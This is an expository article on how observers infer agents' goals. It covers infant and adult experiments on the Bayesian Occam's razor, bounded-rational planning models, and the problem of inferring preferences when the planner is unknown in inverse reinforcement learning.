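The infants in the jumping experiment saw the unexplained curve many times, so by this arithmetic they should have come to expect it and looked longer at the straight path. But they looked equally at both. Baker and colleagues mentioned that the infants may not have been sure the circle had a goal at all. The 2006 model can't represent that doubt because every agent in it has a goal. The researchers left random and irrational agents to future work.

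The infants who saw the obstacle preferred the simpler goal when a complex one would have explained the jump about as well. The Bayesian Occam's razor predicts this preference, but so does Gergely and Csibra's non-probabilistic rule that agents reach their goals efficiently. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to show that infants' expectations shift gradually as evidence for a subgoal builds up, as adults' did in the mouse experiment.

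### Could the infants have copied for another reason?

In 2011, Markus Paulus, Sabine Hunnius and colleagues, including Bekkering, a co-author of the original study, rejected the rational explanation of the light-box result. They proposed a two-stage model that relies on *motor resonance*, in which seeing an action activates the infant's own way of performing it, and on the infant linking that movement to its effect, such as the light coming on. Buttelmann and Zmyj assessed the model in a 2012 commentary, *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*.

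Infants of this age need their hands for support when they lean forward to touch something with their heads. The adult with free hands rested them on the table, so the infants could make the same movement. The adult holding the blanket leaned forward without support, which the infants could not easily do. On this account, infants copied the first adult more often because her action was closer to their own abilities, and they did not need to consider why she used her head.

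According to the Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking*, scientists at the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences concluded after a replication study that a distraction during the experiment had probably caused the difference. Infants may look at the unusual sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket and take in less of the head press.

The light-box result is therefore weak evidence that infants infer complex goals. *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions* (Schachner and Carey, 2013) cites a study that avoids one of these objections. Malinda Carpenter, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello showed 12- and 18-month-olds an adult making a toy mouse hop across a table. The mouse ended up either in a toy house or at the same spot without the house. Infants copied the hopping much more often when there was no house. Motor resonance doesn't explain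 this difference, because the adult's movement was the same in both cases. Distraction might still explain it, because the house gave infants something else to look at.

### When the movement is the goal

Adena Schachner and Susan Carey ran three experiments on how adults interpret actions such as dancing, which are plainly intentional but don't seem to achieve anything. One experiment kept the objects in view the same. Schachner and Carey proposed that people treat the movement itself as the goal, but only when no ordinary goal would make it efficient.

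In the first experiment, 128 people watched a cartoon character called Tim jump, slide to one side and back, jump, and slide to the other side. For 26 of them, the scene contained coloured balls and boxes, and Tim's movements sorted the balls by colour. All 26 said that Tim meant to sort the balls. The other 102 saw an empty scene. Of these, 50 said that Tim meant to make the movements themselves, and 33 guessed a goal beyond the movements, such as reaching for something high up.

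People's predictions matched their explanations. When the next ball belonged on the side that would break the left-right pattern, 24 of the 26 expected Tim to break it. In the empty scene, 36 of the 43 people who had named only the movement as the goal expected the pattern to continue. Those who had named an outside goal were divided.

In the second experiment, a machine pushed Tim along the same path while he slept. None of the 30 people who saw this said the movements were his goal, compared with 14 of 30 who saw him move by himself.

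In the third experiment, Tim held a star, and a box marked with a star was nearby. He jumped towards the box, and in some versions he then jumped away and back again, making up to five sets of jumps in all.

| Sets of jumps | 1 (towards only) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People out of 30 who said the movement was the goal | 0 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 10 |

The box and the star were in every version, so they can't explain the difference between the first version and the rest. This makes distraction a less likely explanation for adults, but the question remains open for infants.

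Schachner and Carey explained their results by the Bayesian Occam's razor. Any movement could be someone's goal, so the class of movement goals can explain any movement, but each particular one gets a tiny share of the prior. This penalty is large on the grid, where nine possible actions at each step allow about 3.5 billion sequences of ten steps. If an observer thinks each sequence is equally likely to be the intended dance, and that the dancer makes no mistakes, the class gives each sequence a probability of 1 in 3.5 billion.

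If the agent takes ten steps due east to a box, the simple goal of reaching the box gives this path a probability of 0.0075 at β = 2, and explains it better than a movement goal by 17 nats. If the agent instead takes five steps towards a distant box and five steps back, the simple goal gives the path a probability of only about 1 in 78 billion, and a movement goal explains it about 22 times better. The movement goal's advantage would be greater if the observer thought "back and forth" a more likely dance than a jumble of steps.

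If an agent picks each step at random, every ten-step sequence also has a probability of 1 in 3.5 billion. A jumble of steps seen once is therefore no better evidence of a dance than of aimless wandering. This may be why people in the second experiment needed signs that Tim was moving on purpose. Repetition can be such a sign. There are only 59,049 possible goals of the form "this five-step sequence, done twice", so when an agent performs the same five steps twice, its path is 59,049 times more probable under goals of that form than under random movement. Schachner and Carey likewise suggested that patterns help people recognise an action as intentional.

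But in the third experiment, more repetition didn't lead more people to choose a movement goal. Many of them had thought of other explanations, such as that Tim was teasing the box or hesitating to put the star in it, and further jumps back and forth fit these too.

The results also conflict with a narrower definition of a goal, under which an action is goal-directed only if it efficiently changes something in the world. Schachner and Carey cited Csibra (2003), *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, among the works that use this definition. Nakahashi and colleagues, who ran the warehouse experiment, later cited Schachner and Carey's study as evidence that people infer goals just complex enough to make sense of an action.

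### Do adults penalise flexibility?

Schachner and Carey never told people how likely each goal was beforehand, so a general dislike of odd goals could have produced the same answers. Blanchard, Lombrozo and Nichols (2018), in *Bayesian Occam’s Razor Is a Razor of the People*, made the explanations equally likely in advance, so any preference between them had to come from how widely each explanation's predictions were spread over the possible outcomes.

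In their first experiment, 178 people had to decide whether a mother and two babies, each with two red spots, belonged to one of two frog-like species. The species were equally common, and babies inherited their mother's number of spots. A quarter of "velmos" had two spots. "Zorgits" always had two spots in one version of the story, one to four in another, and one to 100 in a third, with every number in the range equally likely.

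The second experiment tested whether people could resist an explanation that fit the data better. Children trick-or-treating at the Millers' house on Halloween had taken 99 bags of M&Ms and 99 bags of Skittles from one of two pumpkins, which was chosen at random. Mrs Miller's pumpkin always held 160 bags of M&Ms and 140 of Skittles, so this haul was fairly improbable (probability 0.026) if it came from hers. In one version of the experiment, Mr Miller's pumpkin held exactly 100 bags of each candy. In the other versions, a computer picked the number of bags of each candy at random, either from 91 to 100 or from 1 to 100.

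If the computer had picked 99 both times, the children's haul would have been certain, so the best-fitting version of the Mr Miller explanation fits far better than Mrs Miller's pumpkin. But numbers from 1 to 100 give 10,000 possible pairs, and only four provide enough of both sweets. The probability of the haul, averaged over all the pairs, is 0.00025.

The table gives the odds in favour of the zorgits or Mr Miller. People's ratings ran from 1 (strongly favouring the velmos or Mrs Miller) to 6 (strongly favouring the zorgits or Mr Miller).

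| Range of possibilities | Frogs: odds from Bayes' rule | Frogs: mean rating | Sweets: odds from Bayes' rule | Sweets: mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 4 to 1 | 4.62 | 19 to 1 | 4.34 |
| Narrow | Even | 3.95 | About even | 3.39 |
| Wide | 1 to 25 | 2.55 | 1 to 104 | 2.51 |

People penalised an explanation more when it allowed a wider range of possibilities, even when one of those possibilities fitted perfectly. An observer who judged by best fit would have chosen Mr Miller every time. This penalty is the most direct evidence that people's judgements reflect something like averaging.

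The ratings are better evidence for the direction of the penalty than for its size. Going from a fixed number to the widest range changes the odds by a factor of 100 for the frogs and about 2,000 for the sweets, but the ratings fell by about two points in both cases. A six-point scale is too coarse to show whether people noticed the difference.

People also seem to have relied on intuition, since only 6% mentioned anything related to flexibility when explaining their choices in the first experiment, and 11% in the second. The researchers excluded 68 people from the first experiment and 91 from the second, a third of those who took part, for failing a comprehension check. The results therefore come from people who understood the ranges, whereas someone watching a commuter has to work out the range of possible errands without being told.

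*How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* reports similar results. In preregistered experiments, for which the researchers set out their plans in advance, people tended to prefer the simpler of two explanations for uncertain data. Their preferences matched the predictions of formal theories that penalise excessive flexibility.

### Overfitting by eye

People do less well when they can see how closely an explanation fits. In *Simplicity and Goodness-of-Fit in Explanation*, Johnson, Jin and Keil (2014) showed 75 people 16 scatterplots and asked them to choose among four curves for each. The curves ranged from a straight line (degree 1) to one with up to three bends (degree 4). Degree 2 was best for half of the plots and degree 3 for the other half, according to two standard statistical criteria that reward fit and penalise extra parameters.

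The ideal average degree was therefore 2.5, but people chose an average of 2.72, a small but significant bias towards overfitting. They also barely distinguished the two kinds of plot, choosing an average of 2.59 when the right degree was 2 and 2.85 when it was 3.

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the curves but moved the points so that the more complex curves fitted slightly worse than the simpler ones. The average choice among 65 people fell to 2.12, so people did value simplicity and had chosen complex curves in the first experiment because those fitted better. But they still often chose a curve more complex than the straight line, which was now both the simplest and the best fit.

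A third experiment suggested why. When asked only how closely each curve fitted the points, 113 people rated the straight lines as the worst fit, although these lines fitted best. Another 40 people rated how complex the curves looked. After controlling for actual fit, the researchers found that curves that looked more complex got higher ratings for fit. Johnson and colleagues called this a *complexity heuristic*. People may have learned that complicated explanations usually fit better, or they may assume that nobody would propose one without a good reason.

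An observer with this habit might overestimate how well "home by way of the market" explains a commuter's walk, which would cancel some of the penalty for the subgoal. Two opposite errors could then produce nearly the same answers as a correct calculation, and a high correlation between a model's predictions and people's judgements would not reveal them.

The bias may also depend on whether people have to think of the explanation themselves. Johnson and colleagues noted earlier research finding that people who drew their own curves had the opposite bias and made them too simple. In the maze experiments the test routes suggested a subgoal, but people watching a path usually have to come up with one themselves.

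### Liking simplicity for its own sake

An observer can also favour simple explanations more than averaging justifies. Lombrozo (2007) found that people use simplicity to judge an explanation's prior probability when they lack clear information. Johnson and colleagues reported that 80% of people chose an explanation with one cause over an equally probable one with several causes, and that 40% still chose the simpler explanation when it was ten times less probable.

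These people had been told the probabilities, so Bayes' rule doesn't account for their choice. They behaved like observers who, when inferring goals, add an explicit penalty for a subgoal on top of the implicit one. Such a penalty can be reasonable if errands are rare, but it becomes a bias if the observer keeps it after learning how common they are.

Whether people prefer simpler goals also depends on how simplicity is defined. Blanchard and colleagues cited *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, by Pacer and Lombrozo, for the finding that people prefer explanations with fewer "root" causes, meaning causes that nothing else in the explanation accounts for. If the same is true of goals, people should more readily accept a subgoal that another goal explains. Fetching the house keys on the way home follows from wanting to get in, so it adds no new root, whereas posting a letter would add one.

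The third maze experiment can't separate a dislike of complex goals from the effect of averaging, because the number of places that could be subgoals didn't vary. A variation that could separate them would show two groups a commuter making the same detour past a single shop, on a map with five shops for one group and 50 for the other. With the same prior probability of an errand, averaging makes that shop ten times less likely to be a subgoal on the second map, a difference of 2.3 nats. People who simply dislike complex goals should give the same answer for both maps.

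## What goes wrong when the observer misjudges how the agent plans

In most of the examples so far, the observer knows the agent's penalty for each step, knows that the agent can see the whole map, and knows how it chooses its steps. A real observer can be wrong about any of these. An agent that keeps avoiding something or making the same error takes the same detour every time, which counts as evidence for a subgoal under the subgoal model.

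### A puddle the observer cannot see

In the small detour from the section on repeated paths, a commuter two squares due west of home goes north-east and then south-east instead of straight east. This time the commuter has no subgoal and is avoiding a puddle, which covers the square between the starting point and home and the square south of that. The commuter always walks round it on the north side. The observer can't see the puddle and takes β to be 2.

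As before, a subgoal at the turning point improves the fit by 1.56 nats per walk, against a single penalty of 4.5 nats.

| Walks seen | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds, false subgoal to simple goal | 1 to 19 | 1.2 to 1 | 27 to 1 | 65,000 to 1 | 380 billion to 1 |

The Bayesian Occam's razor only delays this mistake. If the subgoal could be in any of a million places, the penalty would rise to 13.4 nats, and the observer would make the same mistake after nine walks instead of three.

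The observer still predicts this journey well, because the commuter keeps passing through the turning point, but the predictions fail from a new starting point. The direct route from two squares north of home misses the puddle, so the commuter walks straight south, while the observer expects a visit to the turning point. The straight walk has zero likelihood under the subgoal, so it rules out the subgoal despite all the evidence from the earlier walks. An observer who considers only simple goals and subgoals must then treat those earlier walks as a long run of accidents.

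An observer who also considers places to avoid can do better. Each of the original walks has a probability of 0.44 if the commuter is avoiding the puddle and 0.30 if the commuter has the subgoal, a difference of 0.39 nats in log probability. Even if the prior probability of avoiding this particular puddle is only a tenth of the subgoal's, avoidance becomes the better explanation after about six walks.

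Research on inverse reinforcement learning describes the same problem in general terms. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), an observer who assumes the wrong decision model still infers a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the agent's. A precise, stable answer therefore doesn't show that the observer's model of planning is right.

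In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who tends not to notice ice and crosses icy patches on the way to a goal, risking a slide into an obstacle. They then fitted a model that wrongly assumed the driver noticed everything. They gave the model the true rewards for reaching the goal and hitting obstacles, and let it add a bonus for driving over ice. Such a bonus works much like a false subgoal.

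Even with the bonus, the model fitted badly. The real driver used two icy patches about equally often, but the fitted model's driver used the first, largely avoided the second and sometimes never reached the goal. An observer can tell from a poor fit like this that the planning model is wrong. In the puddle example, the observer has no such evidence as long as the commuter starts from the same place.

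### Agents that plan a few steps at a time

One remedy is to give the observer a more realistic model of how the agent plans. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, the agent has a random *search budget*, which limits how many states it considers before acting. It searches ahead, favouring states that seem to take little effort to reach and to be close to the goal, until it finds the goal or the budget runs out. It then follows the resulting partial plan and plans again when it reaches the end or meets something unexpected. The observer keeps several hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan, and extends a plan only when the agent has moved beyond it.

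Such an agent can set off for a gem behind two locked doors, realise too late that it needs a second key, and go back for it. The return then results from one failure to look ahead rather than several separate errors.

In a pilot study, eight people watched ten paths through mazes of this kind, six of which included poor planning or failure, and judged which gem the agent wanted. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the new model and 0.51 with a softmax model. On one path with backtracking, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80.

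The researchers also tested how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of a path. The softmax method is slow because it must calculate a value for every state, so they also tried a version that was given the paths in advance and concentrated on the states that mattered.

| Task | Possible goals | Limited planner | Softmax | Softmax with advance sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
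| Taxi | 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Block Words | 5 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Computer intrusion | 20 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The limited planner beat the ordinary softmax method in three of the four tasks, but the version with advance sight beat the limited planner in all four. By this measure, much of the limited planner's advantage came from faster computation. However, the limited planner gave the true goal a higher probability than the advance-sight version did in every task except the taxi one.

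Inference can become less accurate when the observer assumes the agent plans better than it does. In Block Words, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.43 when the simulated agents judged their progress by a cruder rule than the observer assumed. With paths from five human players, the method ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in Block Words.

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) added two other kinds of mistake. The agent can briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, such as a misspelled word, or carry out an action it did not plan. In the maze experiment, 18 people judged 16 paths. On one path, the agent used up a key on the first of two doors and could no longer reach the red gem. People recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the door. The softmax model's inference shifted towards the yellow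 gem, the only one still within reach without a key.

In the second experiment, 27 people watched agents play Block Words. When an agent spelled "paer", people inferred "pear", while the softmax model favoured "reap", which took fewer moves from there. The full model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 for the words. Simpler models did slightly better on some kinds of mistake, including accidental actions in the maze. Alanqary and colleagues designed the paths to contain the kinds of mistake their model covers, and they never offered a subgoal as a rival explanation. The results therefore show that people allow for mistakes, but they don't show when people would explain a path by a mistake rather than a subgoal.

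As a rough example, suppose someone leaves the office, walks ten squares towards home, returns to the office and then goes home. The trip wastes 20 squares, so at β = 2, explaining it as noise lowers the log-probability by about 40 nats. If people forget their keys on one evening in 50 and are equally likely to remember at any of the ten squares, explaining the trip by forgotten keys lowers the log-probability by only 6.2 nats. Explaining it by two deliberate subgoals, the turning point and the office, lowers it by 10.8 nats under the general prior from Baker's thesis.

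Forgetfulness is the best explanation after one such evening. If the person turns back at the same square on a second evening, the total penalty for forgetfulness is 12.4 nats, while the penalty for the two subgoals is still 10.8. The observer may then prefer a third explanation, such as a habit of checking for keys at that corner, but that hypothesis needs a prior too.

### Agents with mistaken beliefs

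In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Julian Jara-Ettinger, Saxe and Tenenbaum dropped the assumption that the agent can see the whole map. In their example, a hungry student walks past a Korean food truck to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and returns to the Korean one. An observer who assumes the student knew what was behind the building has to attribute the detour to noise or to a subgoal at the corner. People more naturally infer that the student wanted Mexican food, which neither truck sells, and hoped to find it there.

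The observer reaches this conclusion by inferring beliefs and desires together:

P(belief, desire | path) ∝ P(path | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The likelihood comes from a planner that chooses the best action given what the agent believes and updates those beliefs when the agent sees something new. Looking behind the building makes sense if the chance of finding the Mexican truck, multiplied by how much the student prefers it, outweighs the effort of looking.

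If looking adds six squares to the walk, a student who thinks the chance of finding Mexican food is one in two must value it over Korean by at least 12 squares of walking. A student who thinks the chance is one in ten must value it by at least 60. The observer can't tell from the trip alone how strong the preference is without knowing what chance the student assigned. Each belief the observer allows also spreads the prior over more combinations of belief and preference, all of which the observer must compare when applying the razor. Knowing what the student could see can help the observer narrow them down.

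### Agents that are less reliable in some places

A commuter might be reliable on familiar streets and erratic at a confusing junction. Lerner (2024) proposed replacing the single β with a function β(s) that can vary by state, in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*. The probability of a path then depends on the sum of β(s) × cost(s) over the states it visits.

The predictions depend only on the product of β and cost in each state, so doubling one and halving the other leaves them unchanged. From one person's paths, the observer can't tell whether a street is unimportant to that person or merely confusing. Lerner proposes watching several people who share a goal but find different places difficult. A small grid-world test recovered the right values, but Lerner did not carry out the planned experiments with human data.

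Letting β vary also wouldn't explain the puddle. In the step-by-step models used here, lowering β at the first square makes the commuter's steps scatter in all directions. The observed step north-east has a probability of 0.11 at β = 2, and no value of β raises it above 0.15. With the subgoal, its probability is 0.55. Local unreliability is a poor explanation when someone's paths always stray in the same direction at a given place, though it is a good one when the paths vary there.

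### If the planner could be anything

Each of these remedies adds planners to the observer's list. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what would happen if the list included every possible planner. In their terms, a *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state, and a planner is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. They assumed that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so watching for longer can't help.

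Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because for every policy there is a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that policy. A commuter who goes home every evening could therefore have any goal.

The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. A program can generate the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so no planner and reward that explain the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy itself.

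But the observer can also start from the policy and construct a pair that is only a few instructions longer than the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann gave three *degenerate* pairs of this kind.

| Planner | Reward | What it means for the commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows the policy | Zero for everything | Wants nothing and walks this way anyway |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in the policy, 0 for others | Wants to take exactly these steps |
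| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in the policy, 0 for others | Hates exactly these steps and always does what it hates most |

Because each pair is only slightly longer than the policy, all three are among the simplest explanations. A similar problem arises even if the observer has found the right pair. If the sign of the reward is reversed and the planner is changed to reverse it back before planning, the behaviour stays the same and very little complexity is added. Simplicity therefore hardly distinguishes someone who wants to get home and plans well from someone who wants to stay away and plans as badly as possible.

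The last step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that an explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. People disagree about this, so behaviour alone doesn't seem to settle it. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people want or what counts as rational, which observation alone can't supply.

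Inverse planning avoids the problem by fixing the planner in advance. The softmax rule depends only on the product βQ, so an agent with β = 2 and values Q behaves like one with β = −2 and values −Q. Baker and colleagues considered only positive values of β, which excludes the second agent before the observer sees any path. The observer can then use the razor to compare goals, because the planner is the same for all of them. The razor's success in the maze experiments doesn't show that the observer could also have used it to infer the planner.

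### Replies to the argument

One reply is that the reasonable explanation might be the simplest. On the grid of 136 squares, listing one of nine actions for every square takes 431 bits. Suppose a program for finding shortest paths takes 200 bits and naming the commuter's home takes 7, so together they describe the policy in 207 bits. If that is the shortest description, a degenerate pair has to contain the same program plus some extra instructions, so it will be slightly longer.

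Small differences in length can matter because each extra bit halves the prior. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the reasonable pair is about a million times as probable. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the degenerate pairs are within some constant of the simplest. In a report published by NeurIPS (2018), one referee objected that this constant could be large and that the paper had not justified its assumption about the complexity of human biases. The authors' response convinced the referee on the second point.

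This reply works best for agents that really are simple planners. The shortest program for a person's behaviour may not contain a separate planner and reward. If it doesn't, the reasonable pair must include extra information about how to separate them. Nobody has measured these program lengths for a person, so both the conjecture and the reply remain open.

A different definition of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that degenerate pairs are still among the simplest when the measure includes running time, though for two of the three this requires an extra assumption. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but an observer could still meet that requirement by using one degenerate pair in half of the states and another in the rest. They also conceded that the result is false in some programming languages, so the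 theorem applies only to languages that can express the necessary operations briefly.

Even when an explanation and its reverse make the same predictions, someone who wants to help the commuter has to choose between them, because taking the commuter home is a favour under one and a harm under the other. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, accepts that this kind of choice doesn't matter in physics, where two theories that always agree keep the same relative probability whatever the data, and a scientist can use either.

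Examining the agent's reasoning might help the observer infer its goal. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice makes the same call in a poker game with Bob whether she wants to win money or to flatter him by letting him win. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high, she probably wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's confident behaviour and calls when it is low, she probably wants him to win. The observer still has to know what the steps in her reasoning represent.

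### How much a wrong planner matters

Observers never know exactly how the agent plans, so it matters which errors are harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that inference with the standard models is robust to some errors but highly sensitive to others. A slight error about how much the agent discounts later rewards, or about where its actions lead, can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. The paper also found that even with the right planner, a reward that works where the observer learned it may fail in a new environment, as the false subgoal did from a new starting point.

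An error about β can be much milder. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers agents whose behaviour depends only on β multiplied by the reward. An observer who assumes half the true β can infer rewards twice as large and still predict the behaviour correctly. The agent's shortfall from what the observer considers ideal grows with the square of the mismatch, so small errors do little harm. Baker and colleagues' models fix the cost of a step, so an observer who sets β too high can't compensate by lowering that cost and may add subgoals instead.

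Some errors also fade with more data. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026), the observer watches an agent make 2,000 choices among four options as it learns which gives the most reward. If the observer is wrong about how uncertain the agent was at the start, the inferences are worst early on and generally improve, because the agent's initial beliefs matter less as it learns. The error caused by the commuter's puddle doesn't fade with more data, because the puddle influences every walk.

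*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion and proposes collecting another kind of evidence. The observer first watches people do tasks whose rewards are known, and learns from these examples how behaviour relates to reward. For example, the observer could ask the commuter to walk straight home and see whether they still go round the same square. If they do, the detour is not an errand. The method still assumes that people plan the same way whether they choose their own goals or someone else sets them.
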